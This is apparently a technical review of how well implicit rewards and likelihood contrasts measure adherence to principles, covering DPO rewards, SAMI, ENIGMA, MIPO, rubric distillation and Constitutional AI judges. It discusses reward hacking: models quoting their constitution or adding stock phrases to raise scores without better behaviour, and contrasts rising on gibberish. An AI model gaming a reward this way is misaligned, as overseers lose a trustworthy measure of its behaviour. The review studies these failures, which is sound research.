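Here hₖ represents the text before token k of the new response, and hₗ⁺ and hₗ⁻ represent the text before token l of the preferred and rejected responses. The coefficient ρ compares the two tokens themselves. For token a of the new response and token b of a training response,

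ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − π(a in b's place) − π(b in a's place) + Σ_w π(w in a's place) · π(w in b's place)

where w runs over the whole vocabulary. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and similar contexts pass on the training signal in the right direction. If they are different tokens that could each easily take the other's place, ρ is likely to be negative and the signal reverses. Synonyms are often tokens of this kind.

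For "Certainly" and "Yes", ρ is 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.36. For "Certainly" and "No", it is 0 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.34 = −0.06. All the replies follow the same prompt, so the inner products are equal and can be set to 1. The change is then −0.36 − (−0.06) = −0.30, as in the table.

Razin and colleagues prove that if responses are one token long and training changes only the last layer, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good replies from bad ones. Real training changes the whole network, which adds terms the formulas leave out, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in practice.

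### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The simplest experiment used 120 prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses always agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". After training on 80 of the prompts, both kinds of reward ranked the responses perfectly, including those for the other 40 prompts.

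The researchers then reworded the responses to phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit model was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. These are averages over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward was consistently higher for disagreement. The wording may explain part of this. Both reworded agreeing responses begin with "My", as did two of the four original disagreeing ones, so training would have lowered the probability of that opening. There were also only two new responses on each side, making four possible pairs. The experiment shows that the reward can depend on superficial wording, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

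A larger experiment used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The other test sets contained mathematics and programming problems. The last column of the table gives results for a version of P(True), the probability of "Yes" after training on the same preference pairs.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | Trained "Yes" probability |
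|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.667 |
| French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.660 |
| Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.672 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.497 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.565 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.786 |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Paraphrasing lowered both scores by about the same amount, 6 or 7 points, and translation narrowed the gap between them. The agree-or-disagree experiment showed that rewording hurts the implicit reward more, but the real data don't show this. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary held-out responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording, so the gap should appear on those responses too. This is plausible, but it makes the paraphrase test less informative.

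The gap on held-out pairs also conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found the two rewards about equally accurate on their own datasets. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, and a reward trained on many wordings has less need to generalise to new ones.

The implicit reward clearly outscored the explicit model on two of the three test sets from new subjects. It averaged 0.720 on mathematics and code, while the explicit model averaged 0.621. When trained on mathematics instead, both scored 0.97 on held-out problems of the same kind, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit model scored 0.988 and the implicit reward 0.515. On code, the implicit reward again scored higher, 0.740 to 0.604.

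Strangely, an implicit reward trained on general chat ranked the RewardBench mathematics pairs much better than one trained on mathematics, while the explicit model did better when trained on mathematics. A difference in style between the right and wrong solutions might explain this. The researchers leave for future work the question of when and why the implicit reward generalises better.

Experiments ruled out two other explanations for the gap on chat data, at least for one 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap, and neither did averaging the explicit model's hidden representations over every token so that its reward also depended on the middle of the response.

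The "Yes" probability is also a token probability, but it behaved much like the explicit model and ranked the reworded agreeing and disagreeing responses perfectly. The weakness therefore comes from scoring the response's own tokens. A high probability of "Yes" after one response doesn't leave less probability for "Yes" after a paraphrase of it.

### Ranking answers that a model can't produce

Another explanation for the implicit reward's errors was that the same model has to both score answers and write them. Raising the reward of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write that answer, and many problems are harder to solve than to check. On this view, a model that can't solve a problem will also rank solutions to it badly.

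Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one in a large network can be very hard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When they asked the same model to write a route for each network, it produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

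This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. The researchers prove that the reward can place every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct answers rises by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.01, that factor is about 2.7. A model that originally solved the problem once in a billion attempts would still need several hundred million attempts to solve it.

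The same reasoning applies to rules: a model that almost never manages to avoid punctuation could in principle have an implicit reward that is reliably higher for responses without it. In one of the training runs by Chen and colleagues, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly by likelihood rose at first, along with GPT-4's ratings of its writing. Later in training, the ranking kept improving while the writing got worse.

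### Requests for a particular kind of response

Most preference datasets don't show whether a reward responds to what the prompt asks for, because a generally good response can win regardless. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four prompts, each describing a situation that suited one of the responses. For a task about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asked for a precise definition for legal documents and another for a relaxed explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

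Each response is the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A reward that always preferred the same style would therefore get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. This makes the benchmark closer to a test of rule-following than the others, although its prompts describe a need and don't state a rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Score | Model | Pairs | Best of four |
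|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Tulu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Implicit reward | Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| Explicit reward | Tulu 3 8B | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Explicit reward | Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Probability of "YES" | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| Weighted log-likelihood | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.3 | 37.2 |

Both implicit rewards were only about 5 points better than a score that ignored the request. The Skywork model scored much higher than both, but it has a different base model and different training data. The gap on pairs falls from 14.6 points to 7.3 when the comparison is limited to the two Tulu models, which share a base model. Even this comparison isn't fully controlled, because Zhou and Li evaluated existing models without retraining them on the same preferences.

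The last two rows are more surprising, because neither score uses a model trained as a reward. The "YES" probability came from asking an ordinary chat model whether the response was good, with attention to relevance and factual accuracy. It beat the Tulu explicit model but was less stable, ranking the four responses identically under all three versions of a prompt only 35% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

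The weighted log-likelihood multiplies each token's log-probability by 0.93 once for every token before it, so about half of the total weight falls on the first ten tokens. This reduces the effect of length and suits a test in which a response's style may be obvious from its opening, but it would work much less well for a rule about the last paragraph. The result still suggests that a model's ordinary probabilities can better reflect what a prompt asks for than an implicit reward trained on general preferences does.

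Language models generated all the prompts and responses in this benchmark, and the researchers excluded responses with standard refusals. The order might be different with requests from real users.

### Reading a model's values from log-probability differences

The same log-ratio can also describe what a model favours, without any preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that, under mild conditions, any two models define an implicit reward. Training the first model on that reward would produce the second, even if the second was not actually made that way. They mostly compared Llama models with Gemma models, and neither family was developed from the other.

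They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the two models' probabilities for every token that both vocabularies contain. The plain log-ratio gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. To prevent this, they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the first and second models' probabilities of the token. Suppose a junk token rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, while a real answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The junk token has the larger log-ratio, 6.9 against 1.6, but its weighted score is about three billionths, while the real answer's is 0.48.

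With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The lowest-scoring token was a formatting mark for bold text, so a large difference in log-probability need not have anything to do with values.

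To check the weighted score on one case with a known answer, the study fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, then compared it with the original. The weighted score recovered the ten words better than the other scores it tried. This is the study's only comparison of a tuned model with its own starting point, and the training targeted single words directly. A principle such as "respect legitimate authority" would affect longer responses in less obvious ways.

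The study also shows that explicit reward models' scores depend on their base models as well as their training labels. Ten leading reward models differed from one another in the same direction as their base models did. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on the same 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed only early in training. It took roughly 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset to largely remove the difference, and even then models based on Qwen still differed from both families.

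An implicit reward that compares a model with its own starting point might avoid some of this inheritance, because it is zero for every response before training begins. Christian and colleagues didn't test that, but they do show that the choice of reference matters. Comparing a tuned Llama model with Gemma would mix the effects of the tuning with older differences between the two model families.

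### From preferences to rules

None of the preference datasets in these tests had labels for whether a response followed a written rule, so ranking accuracy on them is evidence about rule-following only to the extent that people preferred the compliant response.

Suppose the rule is "use at most 100 words" and exactly one response in each of 100 preference pairs obeys it. Suppose also that annotators judging general quality preferred the compliant response in 55 pairs. A reward that reproduced every label would rank the compliant response higher 55% of the time. A reward with 65% ranking accuracy would do so only about 51.5% of the time if its errors were unrelated to length (0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45). But if the labels recorded which response obeyed the rule, 65% accuracy would mean ranking the compliant response higher 65% of the time.

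Even when the labels are based on the rule, a ranking test is not enough to show that the implicit reward measures compliance if the test responses are worded like the training responses. In Razin and colleagues' agree-or-disagree experiment, every label followed what was in effect the rule "agree with the statement". The implicit reward scored 100% on new prompts with the old wording, and would have looked like an excellent measure of compliance if they had tested only that wording.

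## Training experiments that reward the link between principle and response

A ranking test checks which responses score highest without changing the model. Several groups have instead trained models to increase the likelihood contrast between principles and responses, then checked whether the new responses were better. If an outside judge finds that adherence also rose, the contrast and adherence are probably connected, at least on average.

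### How SAMI trains a model

Fränken and colleagues call their method Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information (SAMI). In their dialogue experiment, it worked like this:

1. Claude 3 Opus wrote a "helpful" principle, a "harmless" principle and the opposite of each. The opposite of the helpful one asks for "vague and ambiguous responses". Taking one version of each principle gives four possible constitutions.
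2. For each user query, the algorithm drew two constitutions, and the model wrote one response under each.
3. The model computed the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions, which fills a two-by-two table.
4. Training made each response more probable under its own constitution relative to the other one. It also made each constitution favour its own response over the other response.
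5. The trained model wrote new responses, and training started again from the original model with those. There were three rounds, with two, four and six updates to the model's weights, each based on 128 queries.

Suppose the two constitutions are "answer in one word" and "answer in a full sentence", and the user asks whether the Moon is bigger than the Earth. The log-likelihoods here are invented.

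| Response | Under "one word" | Under "full sentence" | Share for its own constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | −0.4 | −4.0 | 0.97 |
| "No, the Moon is smaller." | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.88 |

The last column converts the log-likelihoods to probabilities and shows the response's probability under its own constitution divided by the sum of its probabilities under both. This is the same guessing game as before, except that the choice is between two constitutions instead of between a rule and no rule. Someone who reads "No." should be 97% sure that the prompt asked for one word.

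The quantity that training raises is built from these shares. For C constitutions, it is the average over responses of

log [ π(yⱼ|x, cⱼ) / ( (1/C) Σₖ π(yⱼ|x, cₖ) ) ]

where cⱼ is the constitution under which the model wrote response yⱼ. This is a version of InfoNCE, a formula from earlier work on learning by comparison. On average it can't exceed the true mutual information between constitutions and responses, so it is a lower bound. Each term equals log C plus the log of the share, which gives 0.67 and 0.57 for the two responses in the table.

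SAMI averages this with a second term that compares different responses under the same constitution. To derive the second term, Fränken and colleagues assume that all the sampled responses are equally probable overall. Long and short responses usually differ in probability, so some of the problems with length and word frequency return.

### The ceiling on the bound

No share can be greater than 1, so the bound can't be greater than log C, however closely the responses follow their constitutions. With two constitutions, this limit is 0.69 nats (using the natural logarithm) or 1 bit (using base 2). With four, it is 1.39 nats or 2 bits.

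Before any training, Fränken and colleagues report a bound of 1.27 on queries from a helpfulness dataset and 1.91 on queries from a harmlessness dataset, without giving the unit. They used the four dialogue constitutions for this measurement, which limits the bound to 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats, so 1.91 is too high to be in nats. If the figures are in bits, the untrained model had already reached 64% of the ceiling on the first dataset and 96% on the second. A reader of its responses to the harmlessness queries would then typically have put a probability of about 0.94 on the right constitution out of four.

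I would not put much weight on those percentages, as the published code uses natural logarithms.

Adding the two terms without averaging them would raise the ceiling to 2.77 nats. The figures would also fit that ceiling, but the model would be much further from it.

### What GPT-4 preferred

To test whether training improved adherence to the constitution, Fränken and colleagues gave GPT-4 a query, the constitution with both desirable principles, and two responses in random order, and asked which response was more aligned with the constitution. After three rounds of training, GPT-4 chose the trained Mistral-7B's response over the original model's on 66% of the helpfulness queries and 77% of the harmlessness queries.

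The trained model was also compared with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with extensive ordinary instruction training, and won 54% and 57% of the comparisons. Fränken and colleagues conclude that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning. But with 250 queries in each dataset, the standard error is about three points, so the 54% could easily be chance.

These win rates are corrected for length, because GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers and training had made the responses longer. The correction averages two win rates, one for queries where the trained model's response was longer than the original model's and one for the rest. If the trained model wins 80% of 200 comparisons in which it wrote more and 50% of 50 in which it didn't, the plain win rate is 74% and the corrected one is 65%. The correction removes the advantage of being longer more often, but it doesn't adjust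 for how much longer the responses are.

A second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with principles about being concise and comprehensive. The researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct write the principles, to test whether SAMI needs a strong model for that step. They didn't correct for length here, because one of the principles was to keep summaries short.

| Model and task | Bound before training | Win rate against the original model |
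|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, helpfulness queries | 1.27 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, harmlessness queries | 1.91 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 0.10 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, summaries | 0.19 | 63% |

The bound rose during training in all four cases, but its starting level was a poor predictor of how much improvement GPT-4 would find. Mistral-7B gained about as much on summaries, where the bound started near zero, as on dialogue, where it started many times higher. The bound partly measures how different the constitutions are from each other. A vague answer to a harmful request is easy to tell from an uncensored one, but a concise summary may look much like a comprehensive one.

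Using Claude 3 Opus instead of the weaker model to write the principles hardly changed the results (70% and 62%). With either set of principles, the trained Mistral-7B still lost to Mistral-7B-Instruct on summaries slightly more often than it won.

The third experiment is the best evidence that the training teaches something general. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B on 15 principles for summaries, including "talk like a pirate" and "use emojis", along with their opposites. They then tested it on five new principles, which asked for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic summaries. GPT-4 picked the trained model's summaries 60% of the time on the principles from training and 63% on the new ones. When the model first wrote out how it would apply the principles, the figures were 68% and 67%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the 15 training principles, although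 "sarcastic" is fairly close to "humorous", which was one of them.

### Echoes, length and gibberish

The sample responses in the paper suggest that some of the rise in the contrast came from repeating the constitution. Under the helpful principle, responses should be "detailed and insightful". When asked how to make a pumpkin pie, the trained model offered "a detailed and insightful recipe" that was otherwise much like the original model's. Its refusal to suggest pranks with a pen began with "As per the constitution", and it replied to a request for an actor's email address by saying that this was outside the scope of "my constitution".

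These are real counterparts of "One word: the Moon is smaller than the Earth." Calling a recipe insightful makes the constitution easier to recognise but doesn't improve the recipe. Three of the five sample dialogues contain an echo of this kind, but Fränken and colleagues didn't count how common they were. GPT-4 was given the constitution when it chose between responses, so the echoes may have influenced its choices too. If so, the contrast and the win rate would both rise for a reason unrelated to adherence.

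A filter may also have contributed to the harmlessness result. The researchers removed training responses that began with "I'm sorry" so that the model wouldn't learn to be evasive. Under the constitution, responses should offer alternatives to harmful requests, and a model that rarely gives a bare refusal will do better on that requirement regardless of how much the contrast contributes.

Fränken and colleagues warn of two problems, one of which is a length bias like DPO's. They attribute it to how the loss normalises across responses, and found that asking for concise responses could counter it, at least for summaries.

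A model trained for too long, or without some restraint, also starts to forget what it knew and produces "gibberish". The researchers prevent this by stopping early, so the final dialogue model is only six updates away from the original. They also tried a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, but it didn't help in early tests.

Gibberish could score well because nothing in the loss requires the text to stay fluent, and a ratio can rise while both its numerator and denominator fall. Suppose training lowers a response's log-likelihood from −100 to −150 under its own constitution and from −101 to −400 under the other. The share for its own constitution rises from 0.73 to almost 1, even though the model has become far less likely to write the response.

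The loss also doesn't require the responses to match the meaning of the constitutions. A model that was vague when told to be helpful and helpful when told to be vague would have just as high a bound as one that followed both instructions. A model that opened every response with a codeword for its constitution would too. SAMI therefore relies on the original model's weak tendency to follow principles to set the direction of training.

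### ENIGMA and the mismatched answers

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) added a SAMI-style loss to reinforcement learning and trained a small model on the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where they work. The policies served as positive principles, and a language model generated negative ones. The researchers also tried to predict which sets of principles would work well for training.

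For the prediction, they put principles before 1,000 questions from CoT-Collection, a dataset of questions with worked answers, and measured how probable the dataset's reference answers became. One measure is the drop in perplexity when the prompt includes a positive principle. Another is AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a positive principle raises the answers' likelihood more than a negative one does. A third is the mutual-information score for the positive principles minus the score for the negative ones.

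The first set performed badly. Seneque and colleagues attributed this to negative principles that reused the words of the positive ones, so they generated new negative principles and kept the positive ones unchanged.

| Measure | Gemma 3 1B, first negatives | Gemma 3 1B, new negatives | Gemma 3 4B, first negatives | Gemma 3 4B, new negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity drop, positive principles | 8.2% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
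| AUC, positive against negative | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Information score, positive | 6.39 | 6.39 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Information score, negative | 3.97 | −0.05 | 4.42 | −0.02 |
| Difference between the two scores | 2.42 | 6.44 | 2.06 | 6.50 |

The difference in the last row rose sharply only because the negative score fell so much. The positive principles had the same modest effect on the answers as before. Even with the new negatives, an AUC of 0.27 means that a negative principle helped the reference answers more than a positive one did in 73% of pairings.

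These results are compatible because the two measures compare different things. Suppose every negative principle makes every answer more probable by 0.2 bits per token, while positive principles add about 0.1 bits, with each one helping some answers more than others. The negative principles then score higher on likelihood. But since they all have the same effect, you can't tell from an answer which negative principle was in the prompt, and their information score is zero. The positive principles score lower on likelihood but higher on information, because their effects differ.

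The dataset makes it hard to conclude anything about adherence from either measure, because a worked answer to a mathematics problem neither follows nor breaks an editorial policy. Seneque and colleagues chose mismatched questions to keep words from the principles out of the answers, and they predicted that the information score would rise while the likelihood stayed flat. They take this pattern as support for their theory, but one would also expect a flat likelihood if the principles had no bearing on the answers.

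The lower bound of 1.40 bits that Seneque and colleagues report for the positive principles is also puzzling. The reference answers existed before anyone attached a principle to them, so if the principles were attached at random, as they were for training, the true mutual information between principle and answer, given the question, is zero. A valid lower bound on it can't average more than zero. Seneque and colleagues caution that some of their scores are diagnostics and not calibrated estimates.

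After training, the 1-billion-parameter model was tested on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on TruthfulQA. The maximum information score in this table is 1.10 nats.

| Training | Information score | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Reward for format, plus random noise | 0.008 | 18.3% | 33.9% |
| ENIGMA, first negatives | 0.102 | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| ENIGMA, new negatives | 0.094 | 20.5% | 50.2% |

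The information score rose by a similar amount in both ENIGMA runs, and the two models ended with nearly the same score. But truthfulness rose sharply in one run and fell sharply in the other, leaving the models 26 points apart on TruthfulQA. Seneque and colleagues attribute this difference to the quality of the principles, which is possible, but they report only one run of each kind.

The benchmarks also have problems. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and all the models scored below that. The TruthfulQA figure depends on word overlap with reference answers, which include "I have no comment". The better ENIGMA model gave that reply when asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. No judge checked whether any of the responses followed the editorial policies.

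### Preference pairs from right and wrong prompts

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses ordinary DPO to reward the contrast. Its method, MIPO, makes its own preference pairs. Suppose a user with a doctorate in mathematics asks for an explanation of random variables. The model writes the preferred response with the user's background in the prompt. It writes the rejected response without that information, or for a different user, such as a 13-year-old. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, without any judgement of which response is better.

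The contrast appears because of how the pairs are made. Take two responses, A and B, one written with the user's details c in the prompt and one without. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A is the one written with them are

[ log π(A|x, c) − log π(A|x) ] − [ log π(B|x, c) − log π(B|x) ]

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with the likelihood contrast as the reward, so DPO on these pairs trains the model to maximise this contrast, as measured by the original model.

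MIPO deliberately uses the original model to measure the contrast, so the reward for a given response never changes. SAMI uses the model it is training, so that model can raise its score by changing its own probabilities. Nam and colleagues suspect that this encourages reward hacking, meaning a higher score without better behaviour.

A fixed reward can still give its highest score to a response that breaks the rule. At the exact optimum, DPO multiplies a response's original probability by exp(contrast/β). In the earlier Moon example, "No." had a contrast of 2.1, while "One word: the Moon is smaller than the Earth.", which breaks the rule, had 5.0. Before training, "No." is about 270 times as probable as the longer response when the prompt contains the rule. With β at 1, it would still be about 15 times as probable after training. With β at 0.1, the longer response would become about 15 billion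 times as probable as "No." Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a response this rare would seldom appear in the training pairs, which may keep the method safe.

Nam and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On three personalisation datasets, two of them from real users, MIPO improved results by 3% to 16% over putting the user's details in the prompt, and by 51% for one small Qwen model. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which are graded against an answer key, the gains ranged from 1% to 20%, with the largest for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

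For mathematics, the rejected response was an answer to a different question, so the pairs contained no information about which solutions were correct, yet accuracy still rose. Learning to pay closer attention to the prompt seems to help with all kinds of tasks, so the gain in personalisation may not have come from a better grasp of what particular users want.

### Demonstrations and rubrics

Other researchers use the contrast to transfer what a model does with extra text in its prompt to the same model without that text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show the model a worked example c for each task and derive the reward

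r(x, y, c) = log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x)

They start from the formula behind DPO, in which the reward is the log-ratio of the optimal model's probabilities to the current model's. Because the optimal model isn't available, they assume the current model with a good example in its prompt is a close enough substitute.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct requests that required it to call the right software tool. It succeeded 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one. They also read 50 of its reasoning traces and found all of them valid, so it wasn't just copying the example. The model with the example stayed fairly close to its usual behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the examples.

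Using the same reward for a written rule would require the model to follow the rule almost perfectly whenever it appears in the prompt. An example can show a model which tool to call, but a rule only describes what the response should be like. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to avoid the word "Paris" sometimes made that word more likely. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect and favour the other side in a dispute instead of staying neutral. Training on the contrast would reinforce both mistakes.

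A rubric is closer to a set of rules, since it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to write rubrics. A student model then answered each question without the rubric. A teacher, which was a fixed copy with the rubric in its prompt, computed probabilities at every token of the student's answer. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

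Training with a teacher that saw a rubric raised Qwen3-8B's average score on six benchmarks, mostly scientific, from 65.9 to 70.6. Training with a teacher that saw the reference answer instead reached 69.7. Reinforcement learning reached 69.2 with a single score from a model judge and 69.6 with scores based on rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini judged the open-ended answers.

As a control, Gu and colleagues also gave the teacher a rubric for a different question. The other studies would have benefited from this control.

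| Rubric in the teacher's prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 |
| One general rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| Rubric from another question | 70.0 |
| Right rubric with half the items removed | 70.2 |
| Right rubric | 70.6 |

About 87% of the gain remained with the wrong rubric. On RubricHub, a benchmark that scores answers against rubrics, the gain was 4.0 points with the wrong rubric and 4.9 with the right one. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the judge scored one answer to each of 500 questions.

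Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher makes up for a bad rubric by consulting the reference answer, but in the method as they describe it, the teacher sees only the question and the rubric. A simpler explanation is that any rubric makes the model answer more carefully. This resembles the earlier finding that training still succeeded with a worked solution to the wrong problem. In both cases, most of what the student learned from the contrast didn't depend on what the added text required.

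### Why a useful training signal can be a poor measurement

SAMI gives reasonable evidence that raising the contrast a little improves adherence on average when the model already has some tendency to follow the principles. It gives weaker evidence that the contrast tracks adherence, because many things change steadily during training. For example, response length also rose over the three rounds of dialogue training, but it isn't a sensible measure of harmlessness.

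Training can also succeed with a signal that is wrong nearly half the time. Suppose the contrast favours the more compliant of two responses in only 55% of cases, with independent errors. Over the 768 queries in SAMI's last round, there is a more than 99% chance that it would be right for the majority, so the combined update would probably be an improvement. But the same contrast would still be wrong 45% of the time when used to judge a single pair of responses.

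Errors in the same direction don't cancel like this. If responses consistently get a higher contrast when they quote the constitution, more training data will only teach the model to quote it more reliably. The contrast is then a less useful measurement after training than before, because the model has learned to produce responses that the contrast overrates. Near its ceiling, the bound also gives good and bad responses nearly the same score, because almost every response identifies its constitution.

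Fränken and colleagues report only how the bound and the win rate changed on average. A direct test would need little beyond what they already had: two responses to each query and GPT-4's choice between them. It would compute the contrast for both responses with one fixed model and count how often GPT-4 preferred the response with the higher contrast.

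## Comparisons with outside judges and human ratings

A more common way to check whether a response followed a rule is to ask a judge, either a person or another language model. The SAMI experiments used GPT-4 as the judge. A model judge's verdict is made of tokens, so it also comes with probabilities, and their best-known use is in a training method from 2022.

### Probability labels in Constitutional AI

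Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmfulness. The assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The researchers took the probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them as the label for the pair. They trained a preference model, a kind of explicit reward model, on these labels, then used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

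Asking a feedback model to choose between two lettered responses avoids some of the problems with scoring a response's own tokens. To pick the one-word response in the Moon example, the model only needs to put more probability on the letter next to "Nope.", however rare the word is. But the label only compares the two responses, so one of them gets the higher probability even if both break the rule.

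Bai and colleagues mostly used pretrained feedback models, which tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They found that a 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities were "reasonably well-calibrated" on comparison questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training on the probabilities worked much better than training on hard labels of 0 and 1.

The feedback model was no longer calibrated when it reasoned step by step before answering. Its reasoning usually named the better option, so the probability of the letter that followed was close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest value inside it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

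Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.99 trains the preference model toward a reward gap of log 99, or about 4.6, while a label of 0.6 trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. Clamping therefore keeps the rewards from becoming extreme. It also gives 0.61 and 0.999 the same label, so the labels mostly record which letter the feedback model chose and retain little about how confident it was. Reasoning made larger models' choices more accurate. Averaging the probabilities over five lines of reasoning improved accuracy a bit further and could have supplied less extreme labels, but it required generating five times as much reasoning.

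Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than ones trained on human feedback. But with too much training, the assistants started adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies. SAMI's models similarly learned to quote their constitution, so a judge can also give higher scores for phrases that have little to do with the principle.

### How much the principle affects the choice

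A judge's preference is evidence of compliance only if it depends on the principle in the prompt. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked this for Llama-3-8B in *C3AI*, taking the letter with the higher probability as the model's choice. They wrote 50 questions to test ten principles. Each question had one response that fitted the principle and one that didn't. They showed each pair in both orders, for 100 prompts, and the judge picked the fitting response in 90.0% of them. They then paired each question with the nine other principles, for 900 prompts, and the judge still picked the same response 77.1% of the time.

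A judge that ignored the principle and chose whichever response it preferred would get the same percentage in both tests, so only the 13-point difference must come from having the right principle in the prompt. Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute the 77.1% mostly to overlap, since many of the principles also applied to questions written for other principles. This is plausible, because a principle about avoiding harm could well favour a response written to protect someone's privacy. But a general preference for the better-written response would produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

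Reversing the principle would help separate them, because a judge that follows the principle should then switch to the other response. Another option is to let the judge answer that the principle doesn't apply. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measures how often judges agree on whether a principle applies separately from how often they agree on which response it favours. Gu and colleagues similarly found that training with a rubric written for the wrong question kept most of the benefit of training with the right one.

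The rest of the C3AI study used the same judge, Llama-3-8B. It applied 185 principles to 1,800 conversations for which people had already chosen the better response, and its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time on average. On conversations about helpfulness, the generic instruction to choose "the better answer" did best, at 68.5%. The judge also compared a model trained on 58 of Anthropic's principles with a baseline model, and chose the trained model's responses only 45.5% of the time. The figure was 62.7% for a principle against aggression and 23.3% for one about ethical sensitivity. Either the training worked badly for some principles or the judge failed to detect when responses followed them.

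### Accuracy against human choices

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that Llama-3-8B is a weak judge. It tested model judges on 1,030 pairs of responses for which people had marked the one that followed the instruction better. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which some of the judges agreed with the human label, averaged over both orders of presentation. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse response is often more polished but departs from the instruction.

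| Judge | Average | MT-Bench | InstruSum | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 85.7 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.5 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 94.0 | 83.1 |
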